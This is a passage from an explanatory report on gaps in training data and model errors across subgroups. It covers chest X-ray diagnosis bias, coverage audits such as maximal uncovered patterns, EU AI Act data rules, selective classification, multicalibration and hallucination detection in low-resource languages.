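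The training method also affected the gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier of almost equal overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC, but the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on X-rays from other hospitals.

### Prevalence, labels and difficulty

A difference in how common illness is can produce such a gap even if the model has unlimited data. Suppose 70% of older patients and 30% of younger ones are ill. In both age groups, 60% of ill patients have a plainly abnormal X-ray, 30% an unclear one and 10% a normal-looking one. Among healthy patients, 30% of X-rays are unclear and 70% look normal. An unclear image is equally common in ill and healthy patients, so the best estimate of the risk is the rate for the patient's age group. A model that labels a patient ill when the risk is above 50% then gives these results:

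| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk given an unclear image | 70% | 30% |
| Label for an unclear image | Ill | No finding |
| Ill patients marked "no finding" | 10% | 40% |
| Healthy patients marked ill | 30% | 0% |

The younger patients' underdiagnosis rate is 30 points higher, and they get fewer false alarms. In both X-ray studies, groups with more missed illness tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues interpret this pattern as the model amplifying a bias against under-served groups, but differences in prevalence could also produce it, and they do report far fewer ill patients among the under-20s. They argue, however, that unequal underdiagnosis is harmful whatever the prevalence.

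Prevalence can have this effect only if the model can tell the patient's age. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero's internal signals contain this information. In 94% of random pairs of one patient aged 18 to 40 and one older patient, a simple classifier using those signals rated the younger patient as more likely to be in the 18-to-40 group. The researchers also found significant differences in disease prevalence between groups in MIMIC. These findings make prevalence a plausible cause, but they don't show how much of the 20 points it explains.

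Label errors are another possible cause. Nobody had checked whether the programs that read the doctors' reports were equally accurate for every group. The reports may also contain doctors' mistakes, since doctors underdiagnose some diseases more often in women and Black patients. As with the unfair ratings of job candidates, adding more records with the same faults would not help. But automatic labelling can't be the whole explanation, because CheXzero also showed gaps on collections that doctors had labelled directly from the images.

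Some groups may also have illnesses that are harder to see. In the 2021 study, underdiagnosed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A group with more lesions would have more missed illness even if the model detected lesions equally well in every group. The study by Yang and colleagues provides some evidence that difficulty is not the main cause. On 666 CheXpert images, three radiologists had much smaller gaps between groups than CheXzero did. If one group's X-rays were harder to read, the radiologists should have struggled with them too, unless different images are hard for the model than for people.

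### Changing only the patient's description

A researcher can remove all three of these differences by keeping the case fixed and changing only what the model is told about the patient. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) did this with 286 diagnostic puzzles from a radiology journal, rewriting each patient's description in eight versions that combined four racial or ethnic groups with two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version, once from a written account of the images and once from the images themselves. With three prompt styles and three repetitions, this produced 123,552 responses.

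The study reports fourteen significant differences in accuracy, ten by race and four by sex. Ten of the fourteen occurred with basic prompts, and four with prompts that asked the model to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results. None occurred with chain-of-thought prompts, which asked the model to think step by step. The models' training data were the same throughout, so if the prompt really removed the differences, a lack of stored information could not have caused them.

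But the differences themselves may be due to chance. The researchers made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex, and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. At that threshold, about 11 racial differences and four sex differences would count as significant on average even if the models ignored race and sex. The researchers made no correction for the number of comparisons because they wanted to find any possible bias.

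A lack of significant results under one prompt is also weak evidence that the prompt helped. When Gemini diagnosed women from images, the odds of a correct answer for Black patients were 0.85 times those for Hispanic patients with the basic prompt (95% interval 0.74 to 0.99) and 0.93 times with the step-by-step prompt (95% interval 0.81 to 1.07). Only the first result is significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the two prompts may have had the same effect.

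Whatever the cause, the differences were small. GPT-5's accuracy with written findings stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% across all eight versions and all three prompts. This suggests that a word such as "Black" or "female" in a patient's description had little effect on the model's accuracy. It provides no evidence about errors that arise from the images, because every version of a case used the same images.

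## Data audits that count combinations of attributes

The researchers who measured errors in released speech and X-ray systems could often only guess which groups were rare in the training data. A developer who holds the data can count the examples from each group before training a model. Counting one attribute at a time misses rare combinations, but a full list of combinations with few examples is usually too long to read. Asudeh and colleagues designed an audit that lists only the broadest of these combinations.

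### Maximal uncovered patterns

Dropping one of the values that a pattern fixes gives a parent of that pattern. "Rural women", for instance, has two parents, "women" and "rural people". A pattern P is a maximal uncovered pattern if its coverage (the number of matching records) falls below the chosen minimum τ but all its parents reach τ:

cov(P, D) < τ, and cov(P′, D) ≥ τ for every parent P′

Dropping a fixed value can never lower the count. If every parent reaches τ, every more general pattern therefore reaches it too.

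Suppose a hospital has these 1,214 patient records (the numbers are invented):

| | Urban | Rural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 65 | 400 | 120 | 520 |
| Men 65 and over | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Women under 65 | 350 | 90 | 440 |
| Women 65 and over | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 960 | 254 | 1,214 |

With τ at 30, the only uncovered pattern is rural women aged 65 and over, with four records. Its parents are women aged 65 and over (64 records), rural women (94) and rural people aged 65 and over (44). All three have at least 30 records, so the audit returns rural women aged 65 and over as a maximal uncovered pattern.

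With τ at 50, the 44 rural people aged 65 and over are too few. The pattern's parents, rural people and people aged 65 and over, have 254 records each, so the audit reports all rural people aged 65 and over as a gap. It no longer lists the women separately, because they are part of this broader gap. The list doesn't show that the group has 40 men and four women, so a developer should check the counts inside each gap before deciding how to address it.

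### Searching the patterns

Patterns form a lattice, a network that links each pattern to more general ones above it (its parents) and more specific ones below it. The pattern that matches everyone is at the top. An attribute with c possible values can take any of them or be left unspecified, so it multiplies the number of patterns by c + 1. Three yes/no attributes give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns, and 15 give about 14 million.

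The search can skip many of these because a thin pattern makes all its refinements thin. Every rural woman of 65 and over is also a rural person of 65 and over, so if there are fewer than 50 of the latter, there must be fewer than 50 of the former. Asudeh and colleagues describe three ways to use this rule:

- **From the top down:** The program counts general patterns first and skips the refinements of any thin one. With τ at 50 in the hospital's data, it counts 25 patterns and skips two. The saving is much larger when the thin patterns are near the top.
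- **From the bottom up:** The program counts the most specific patterns first and adds them together. The 40 men and four women give the 44 rural people of 65 and over. It stops climbing when it reaches a pattern with enough records, because everything above that pattern also has enough.
- **Down and then up:** The program adds values until it reaches a thin pattern, such as rural women of 65 and over. It then looks for a thin parent and climbs until there is none. Having found a maximal uncovered pattern, it rules out everything above and below it, since none of those patterns can be maximal.

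The third method was at least as fast as the others on a set of Airbnb listings. With a million listings and up to 17 attributes, all three finished in under two minutes. With 35 attributes, the third method took about ten seconds to find all the gaps that involve only one or two attributes. Only 2,451 of the roughly 50 quadrillion possible patterns have two or fewer fixed values.

No method can be fast on every dataset, because the list of gaps may be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with a dataset of n records and n yes/no attributes, where n is even. Each record has a 1 for a different attribute and 0 for all the others. They set τ to n/2 + 1. A pattern that requires 0 for half the attributes excludes half the records, so it matches n/2, one too few. Each of its parents matches one more record and so reaches τ. Every choice of half the attributes therefore gives a separate maximal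 uncovered pattern. There are 184,756 such choices with 20 attributes and about 138 billion with 40. Because the number of patterns grows exponentially with n, listing them takes exponential time.

Audits of ordinary data can also produce long lists of gaps. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and τ set to 50, the audit found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one pattern fixed a single attribute, fewer than 40 fixed two, and most fixed five or six. A pattern that fixes five yes/no attributes matches only about 31 of 1,000 listings on average, which is already below τ. Asudeh and colleagues suggest concentrating on gaps that involve few attributes, which usually affect more people.

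### Choosing what to collect

One new record can help fill several gaps. With τ at 100, the hospital's data have three maximal uncovered patterns: women of 65 and over (36 short), rural women (6 short) and rural people of 65 and over (56 short). Filling each gap separately would take 98 new patients, but a rural woman of 65 or over counts towards all three, so 56 such women are enough.

Finding the smallest set of additions is a version of the hitting set problem, which involves choosing as few items as possible so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. No known method solves it quickly in every case. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly chooses the combination matching the most unfilled gaps and crosses those gaps off. The result may be larger than the smallest possible set, but the ratio of their sizes grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's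 size. The method crosses off a gap as soon as one chosen combination matches it, so the developer still has to work out how many records of each kind to collect.

The developer also has to decide how specific the combinations should be. Adding the 56 women would bring every pair of values in the hospital's data up to at least 100 patients, but would still leave only 60 rural women aged 65 and over. Bringing all eight full combinations up to 100 would take 206 new patients, because each patient belongs to only one of them.

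Filling only the reported gap can leave narrower ones. With τ at 50, adding six rural men aged 65 and over, and no women, would raise that age group's rural total to 50 and close the reported gap. The audit would then report two new gaps, one for men and one for women, because the group would contain only 46 men and four women.

Asudeh and colleagues also audited the criminal records they used in the recidivism experiment. With τ at 10, each individual value of sex, age, race and marital status had enough records, but the audit found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs of values. One of these pairs was widowed Hispanic people, who had only two records, both of repeat offenders. After the researchers ruled out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as people under 20 who were not single, the greedy method filled the remaining gaps among pairs with only five kinds of people.

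### Coverage as a percentage

Software testers use a different measure, which gives the share of possible combinations that occur at all. For combinations of t values, the t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t values, Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in D, and the bars mean the number of items in a set. The hospital's data contain all 12 pairs and all eight full combinations, so both two-way and three-way coverage are 100%. The four rural women of 65 and over count for as much as the 400 urban men under 65. This weakness led Virginia Tech and NIST to study the frequency of combinations in their pilot.

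A dataset can also have low coverage without any harm, if the missing combinations never occur in practice. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, therefore proposed comparing two datasets with each other. If S is the training data and T is the data a model meets in use, the set-difference coverage is

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

where Tᵗ \ Sᵗ is the set of combinations that appear in T but not in S. Despite its name, a high value is bad. It is 0 if the training data contain every combination met in use, and 1 if they contain none of them.

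Suppose the hospital's four rural women aged 65 and over were missing from its training data. Three-way coverage would fall to 7/8 (87.5%), but two-way coverage would still be 100%, because every pair of values would still occur in someone's record. If the model were then used at a rural clinic for men and women aged 65 and over, the patients would represent two three-way combinations. One of these, rural women aged 65 and over, would be absent from the training data, so the three-way set difference would be 1/2.

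The order of the two datasets matters. Reversing them gives 6/7, the share of training combinations that do not occur at the clinic. That share is high because the clinic serves few kinds of people, and it does not show that the model lacks data about them.

### Do these measures anticipate errors?

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a direct test in which researchers trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: which digit it was, whether that digit normally has a closed loop, how much ink it had, and which of 25 regions it fell into on a map that another network had learned from the images. Each image therefore contained six pairs of attribute values.

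| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, every pair in training data | Accuracy, at least one pair missing | Share of new pairs missing from training data | Share of training pairs missing from new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
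| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

The network did worse on images with a missing pair at every angle, but most of its errors were on images without one. At 15 degrees, only 161 of the 10,000 images had a missing pair, and they accounted for roughly 7% of the errors. The absence of a missing pair was therefore weak evidence that the network would be right, especially at steeper angles.

The measure for the whole dataset was less useful. The share of new pairs missing from the training data stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, which counts training pairs missing from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell, and it may just reflect how different those images looked overall.

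The results also depended on the choice of attributes. Rotation hardly changes the amount of ink or whether a digit has a loop, and without the learned map the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. An audit that omits the relevant attribute can therefore miss the problem entirely. Half of each image's pairs also included the digit itself, which the network was supposed to identify, so this version of the check can't warn a user about a new, unlabelled image.

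Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for the same link in six datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three types of classifier, then compared the training data with the test cases each classifier got right and, separately, with those it got wrong. The set-difference measure differed between the two comparisons in nearly every combination of dataset and classifier, which they take as evidence that it can be used to predict errors.

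The sizes of the two groups could produce much of that difference. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from each group of test cases, and a small group will miss more combinations than a large one. On a typical rice test set of 762 cases, the best classifier got about 701 right and 61 wrong. If there were 100 equally common combinations and errors occurred at random, the right answers would miss about 0.1% of the combinations and the wrong ones about 54%. The measured difference also grew with a classifier's accuracy, as expected if group size is the cause, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors.

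The paper's main proposal is to count combinations after metric learning, which transforms the attributes so that cases from different classes lie further apart. This enlarged the difference in 10 of 18 tests, left it much the same in five and reduced it in all three tests on the rice data. However, the researchers learned the transformation from all the data, including the test labels, and a developer wouldn't have labels for future cases.

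Evidence that filling the gaps helps is also mixed. In the digit study, a network trained on three angles (0, 15 and 30 degrees) was more accurate on images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees than one trained only at 15 degrees. The number of test images with a missing pair fell from 1,337 to 232, and accuracy on the remaining images rose from 75% to 85%. But the three-angle network had a third more training images and had already seen digits at 30 degrees, so better coverage can't explain all of the improvement.

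The upright-digit network did not improve when the researchers adapted it to steeper angles using only images with missing pairs. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Adding images from any region of the learned map that contained a missing pair worked better. A model may need ordinary examples from around a gap as well as the rare ones inside it.

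### Ages, distances and bins

Counting combinations requires a limited number of values for each attribute, so an auditor has to group ages into bins. A boundary at 65 puts a woman of 65 in a different bin from a woman of 64 and in the same bin as a woman of 95. If most of the hospital's 90 younger rural women were in their early sixties, a model might have been trained on many patients similar to a rural woman of 66 and none similar to one of 95, but the audit would treat the two alike.

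Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, replace bins with distance. A new case q is covered by a dataset if

number of records within distance ρ of q ≥ k

where the analyst chooses both ρ and k. With two attributes, such as age and blood pressure, each record is a point on a plane. Draw a circle of radius ρ around every record, and the uncovered region is every place that lies inside fewer than k circles.

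The method avoids comparing every circle with every other by dividing the plane into cells (a Voronoi diagram) so that all the points in a cell have the same k nearest records. A point is covered if all k of those records are within ρ of it. With this diagram, a program can quickly check a new patient and warn a doctor when the data has too few similar patients. The exact method becomes impractical with many attributes, so the researchers estimate the uncovered region from a random sample of points.

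The result depends on what counts as near. The method rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1, so the analyst who uses it in effect decides how many years of age are equivalent to a given difference in blood pressure. If one patient's blood pressure is entered with an extra zero, the range of blood pressures widens, so the other patients appear closer together and gaps may vanish.

### Several linked tables

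A hospital often keeps patient records in one table and visit records in another. To count older rural women who came for surgery, a program has to join the two. *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage in Databases with Multiple Relations* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an insurer whose accident records contain few young people driving new cars. The driver, the car and the road conditions may be in separate tables, and joining them again for every combination of attributes would take too long.

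Lin and colleagues build indexes that record which rows match each value, so a program can count combinations without creating the joined table. They also estimate counts from a sample, because an audit only has to determine whether a combination has at least τ records. A sample is enough to distinguish 4 records from 400, but when the true count is close to τ, the estimate may fall on the wrong side of it.

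Joined tables can also hide gaps, because the audit counts rows rather than people. If the hospital's four rural women aged 65 and over had each visited 12 times, the joined table would contain 48 rows about them. At τ = 30, the audit would no longer flag the group, although the data would still describe only four women. The auditor should count distinct patients instead.

### Images without labels

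Photograph collections usually don't record sex or ethnicity. A program could add these labels, but such programs often make the most mistakes on the groups that an audit is looking for. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) found a dataset in which only 8% of the images that a well-known program labelled as women were labelled correctly. At that rate, only 40 of 500 images labelled as women would show women, so a count based on the labels could hide a serious gap.

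They propose paying crowd workers (people who do small tasks online) to look at the images instead. Proving that a group has at least τ examples can be cheap, because the work stops once the workers have found that many. It is expensive to prove that a group has fewer than τ, because the unchecked images might contain more examples, and workers judging one image at a time might have to look at nearly all of them.

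The researchers reduce the work by asking about sets of images. A worker sees a set and answers one question, such as whether it contains at least one woman. If the answer is no, the program discards the set. If it is yes, the program splits the set in half and asks about each half. For example, 10,000 images make 200 sets of 50. If only four images show women, each in a different set, workers will answer no for 196 sets. Finding the image in each of the other four sets takes at most 12 more questions, so about 250 questions replace 10,000.

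The method saves little work when the group appears in most of the sets but its total is still below τ, because workers answer yes to most questions. One question can cover several small groups, because if their combined count is below τ, each group's count is too. When a labelling program is accurate for the images being audited, workers only need to check its results.

Workers also make mistakes. If a worker overlooks one woman in a set of 50 faces, the program can discard the set and undercount women. Asking several workers and taking the majority answer reduces this risk, but it multiplies the cost and doesn't help if most workers share a wrong idea of what members of an ethnic group look like.

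### Who sets the minimum and chooses the attributes

The hospital's audit returns one group at τ = 30, a larger one at τ = 50 and none at τ = 4. It also returns none at τ = 50 if the auditor counts only sex and age, because the smallest group is then women aged 65 and over, who number 64. A developer who wants the audit to return no groups can lower τ or leave out an attribute.

Asudeh and colleagues leave these decisions to people who know the subject. The rule of thumb of about 30 records is not always enough. If 1% of a group has a complication, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 30 patients from the group includes no one with it, and the model may have no example of the outcome to learn from. The group would still pass the audit, because the audit counts people with given attributes and does not count their outcomes.

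Adding attributes to an audit also turns up more harmless gaps. Auditors can count only the attributes that someone recorded. Few speech datasets note whether a speaker has aphasia, so a standard audit by age, sex and accent would not reveal a shortage of such speakers.

The auditor can at least set τ and the list of attributes before seeing the counts. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* about testing whether an AI system keeps working when conditions change. They say the auditor needs a specific claim to check and a stated criterion for accepting it before weighing the evidence.

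### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring or built into medical devices. Its central requirement is that training, validation and testing data be "relevant, sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose (online guide, *Article 10 data and data governance*). The article also requires developers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and to work out how to address them.

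The article sets no minimum count, so four rural women aged 65 and over among 1,214 patients would be a representative number if such women are equally rare in the population. The duty to identify gaps is closer to a coverage audit, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a gap.

These rules do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but a law passed that summer postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published, so developers still had no official standard for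 what makes data sufficiently representative.

An audit by ethnicity or health may require sensitive data that European privacy law restricts. The new Article 4a of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows developers to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties, which could make it difficult to use outside crowd workers. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

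## Finding gaps from a model's behaviour when the data cannot be counted

A data audit requires access to the training data and a record of the relevant attributes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually can't inspect its training data. Even a developer can't count the speakers with aphasia in a set of recordings if they aren't labelled for it. Both can still run the model and study its outputs.

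The easiest evidence to collect is the model's own confidence, because measuring it requires no correct answers. But low confidence does not reveal every gap, because a model can be confident about groups missing from its training data, just as the classifier confidently labels the white dog "cat".

### Declining the least confident cases

In selective classification, a model declines every case where its confidence is below a threshold, and a person decides those cases instead. The remaining answers are usually more accurate on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested whether every group benefits.

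They used five datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually accompanies the right answer. In one, a set of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lungs have a chest tube, because tubes are a common treatment. A model can learn to rely on the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet.

Such a group can gain nothing when a model declines cases. Suppose, for example, that a model declines every case on which its confidence is below 90%.

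| | Majority (1,000 cases) | Minority (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% or more | 776 right out of 800 | 36 right out of 60 |
| Confidence below 90% | 124 right out of 200 | 24 right out of 40 |
| Accuracy with no cases declined | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy after declining | 97% | 60% |

Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, but the gap between the groups widens from 30 to 37 points. The model also declines to answer twice as large a share of the minority's cases. If it had been right on 30 of the minority's 60 confident cases and 30 of the 40 less confident ones, declining those 40 would have lowered the minority's accuracy from 60% to 50%.

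Jones and colleagues found both patterns. When a model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst-served group fell as the model declined more cases. In three other datasets, the worst-served group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth dataset, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. The models made disproportionately many confident errors on the worst-served groups.

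The researchers also tried group distributionally robust optimisation, the training method that targets whichever group has the highest error. When models trained this way could decline cases, accuracy improved in every group. But the method requires a group label for each training example, and these labels are often missing.

A model may instead be appropriately unsure about a group it has rarely seen. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so having a model decline to answer when it is uncertain can widen existing disparities. Limiting the error rate separately for each group doesn't avoid this. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that a group with a high error rate will then always receive fewer answers.

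An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can compare how often a model declines cases from each group, even without the correct answers. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that these rates are equal at every confidence threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. A higher rate for one group is a reason to look for a gap, but equal rates offer little reassurance, because a model doesn't decline the cases on which it is confidently wrong.

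### Correcting confidence within many groups

Average calibration can also hide overconfidence in some answers that is cancelled out by underconfidence in others. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* gives an example from 87 answers to computer security questions. The average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the model looked well calibrated. But in 34 cases the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and only half of the final answers were right, compared with 90.6% in the other 53 cases. Average confidence was about 76% in both sets.

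Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, at each level of confidence. The groups may overlap, so an older rural woman can count as a woman, as a person over 65 and as a rural resident. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, point out that calibrating each group separately works only if nobody belongs to more than one. The usual method therefore makes repeated corrections:

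1. Collect cases with known correct answers, and record the model's confidence and the groups each case belongs to.
2. For every group and level of confidence, compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right.
3. Find the largest mismatch, taking into account how many cases it affects, and shift the confidence of those cases to the share that were right.
4. Repeat until every group is within a set limit, because correcting one group can disturb another.

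Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use this limit:

average squared mismatch within a group < α / the group's share of all cases

The limit is much looser for small groups. If α is 0.001, the typical mismatch can reach 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half the cases and 32 points for a group that makes up 1%.

Detommaso and colleagues tested multicalibration on four language models and six sets of questions. Nobody had recorded useful attributes for these questions, so the researchers grouped questions with similar meanings or had a language model answer yes/no questions about each one, such as whether it involved mathematics. They then checked the results on 16 subjects, including law and medicine. The typical mismatch, calculated by averaging the squared mismatches across subjects, was about 30 points before correction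 and 15 points after multicalibration. An ordinary method that ignored the groups reduced it to about 16 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the groups.

The basic version of the method also overfitted, because some corrections relied on very few cases. In four of the six sets of questions, its squared error was clearly higher than that of the simplest ordinary method. The researchers fixed this partly by correcting wider ranges of confidence together and stopping when the next correction would affect too few cases. Stopping there prevents corrections based on chance, but it can leave the smallest groups uncorrected.

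Multicalibration therefore needs many labelled examples from each group. Estimating the accuracy of a group's answers to within 10 points takes about 100 examples if around half the answers are right. Checking accuracy at each of ten confidence levels would take about 1,000, but the hospital in the earlier example had only four rural women aged 65 and over.

Someone also has to define the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, gives this as one reason why companies have made little use of multicalibration. Groups based on the wording of questions can help, but they won't capture user attributes that the questions don't reveal.

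### Detecting fabrications in less common languages

A fabrication detector estimates how likely a language model is to have invented an answer. If the detector failed wherever the model did, it would be of little use to the people who get the most invented answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors fail in this way in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Models have much less training text in Bengali and Urdu than in English.

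They asked four open models the same questions in each language and tested three detection methods. One trains a small network on the model's internal signals. The other two ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers differ, much as the error signals for world models compare repeated predictions.

The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A detector that guesses scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. The models' accuracy often fell several times as much as the detectors' scores. On questions about capitals, for example, average accuracy was 66% lower in Urdu than in English, while the score of one trained detector was only 11% lower.

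That comparison makes the detector look better than it is, because its score can't fall much below 50. A fairer measure is the share of its advantage over guessing that it loses. The table applies this measure to the same detector, and to the models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Questions | Language | Model accuracy, English → other | Detector score, English → other | Advantage lost, model | Advantage lost, detector |
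|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Bengali | 77% → 28% | 79 → 74 | 64% | 16% |
| Capitals | Urdu | 77% → 26% | 79 → 70 | 66% | 30% |
| Science, multiple choice | Bengali | 61% → 42% | 80 → 66 | 53% | 48% |
| Humanities, multiple choice | Bengali | 66% → 42% | 79 → 62 | 58% | 60% |

The detector held up much better than the models on questions about capitals, but on the multiple-choice questions it lost about as much of its advantage as they did.

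The detector also needed labelled answers in the language it was checking. Datta and colleagues trained it on 80% of the questions in each language, or about 2,000 questions on capitals. A similar detector trained only on English answers scored about 52 on average for capitals in Urdu, barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages together raised this to 67.

A model's ordinary confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, needs no such training but does worse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. On the same scale, this probability scored 82 in English and 60 in the African languages.

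Some of that difference may arise because the questions are harder for the models in the African languages. The models' confidence is also poor on hard questions in English, where its score fell to 54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the difference remained, depending on the method. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so the comparison can't show whether the remaining difference comes from weaker confidence or harder questions.

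Confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions in the African languages. It could have answered 50.8% if its confidence had been higher for every right answer than for every wrong one. Recalibration reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 43 points to about 5, but the share the model could answer stayed at 7.6%, because recalibration didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence.

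### Searching for confident errors

Finding the errors that confidence hides requires correct answers, which usually cost money. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed their search for unknown unknowns, meaning confident errors, to find as many as possible with a limited number of labels. It uses only the model's outputs and a collection of new cases:

1. **Choose the cases.** The analyst picks a label that would be costly to get wrong, such as "no finding" on an X-ray, and keeps the cases to which the model confidently gave that label.
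2. **Partition them.** A program groups cases with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each part a short description.
3. **Sample each part.** A person labels one case from every part.
4. **Shift the effort.** The program then favours parts that have yielded errors, but keeps some effort for parts with few labels so far.

The last step uses a method for what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. In a simplified form, each part gets the score

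score = average reward so far + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of labels, n is the number from that part, and the next label goes to the part with the highest score. An error earns 1 and each label costs 0.2. Suppose a person has labelled ten cases from each of three parts and found six errors in part A, none in B and three in C. The average rewards are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and the second term is 0.82 for each part. The next label therefore goes to A. As labels from A accumulate, the second term shrinks for A, so C may overtake it. The full method also gives less weight to old results, because removing the errors already found changes how many are left in a part.

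Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on photographs, film reviews and other text, with enough labels for 20% of the confident cases. Errors were concentrated in some parts of the data. Entropy, a measure of how evenly errors were spread, was 32% to 37% lower than when the researchers randomly shuffled the cases among parts of the same sizes. In the cat and dog test, the search spent more labels on white chihuahuas and brown dogs than on white cats, which the classifier usually got right.

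On the photographs, the search collected more reward than labelling cases at random or starting with those the model was least confident about. It also beat two methods that chose the cases least like the training data, although, unlike the search, they had access to that data. This fits the earlier theory, because a rare combination can be close to common ones.

The search works only if errors cluster and the recorded features can separate them from other cases. If a model is wrong about patients whom a nurse visits at home, and their records don't indicate the visits, the program can't separate those patients from the others. Finding no errors is also limited evidence, because if checking 30 labelled cases from one part of the data finds no errors, the error rate there could still be about 10%.

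The choice of reward matters too. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) examined a later search that rewarded finding errors spread widely across the data. On four datasets, labelling the cases the model was least certain about earned more of that reward than the search did. The paper takes this as a sign that the reward was badly designed.

A language model's answers can be checked against a reference work. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes a search that finds factual errors in closed models with a limited number of questions. The search found about 40 times as many errors as one earlier method and 26.7% more than another, at a ninth of the second method's cost per error. The errors showed similar patterns across different families of models. But the search can't find errors about people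 the reference work leaves out, who may also be missing from the training data.

### Synthetic test cases for small subgroups

A developer who suspects a gap may have too few real cases to measure the error. If a model is right for 80% of a subgroup, its measured accuracy on ten test cases has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) propose training a generative model on all the real test data, using it to generate many synthetic members of the subgroup, and measuring the original model's accuracy on those.

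The generator can use relationships it learned from everyone else, though it adds no new information about the subgroup. For example, if blood pressure rises with age in the same way in every group, the synthetic patients can follow that pattern even if the subgroup has only a few real patients. As with shrinkage, the estimate becomes less noisy but may be biased.

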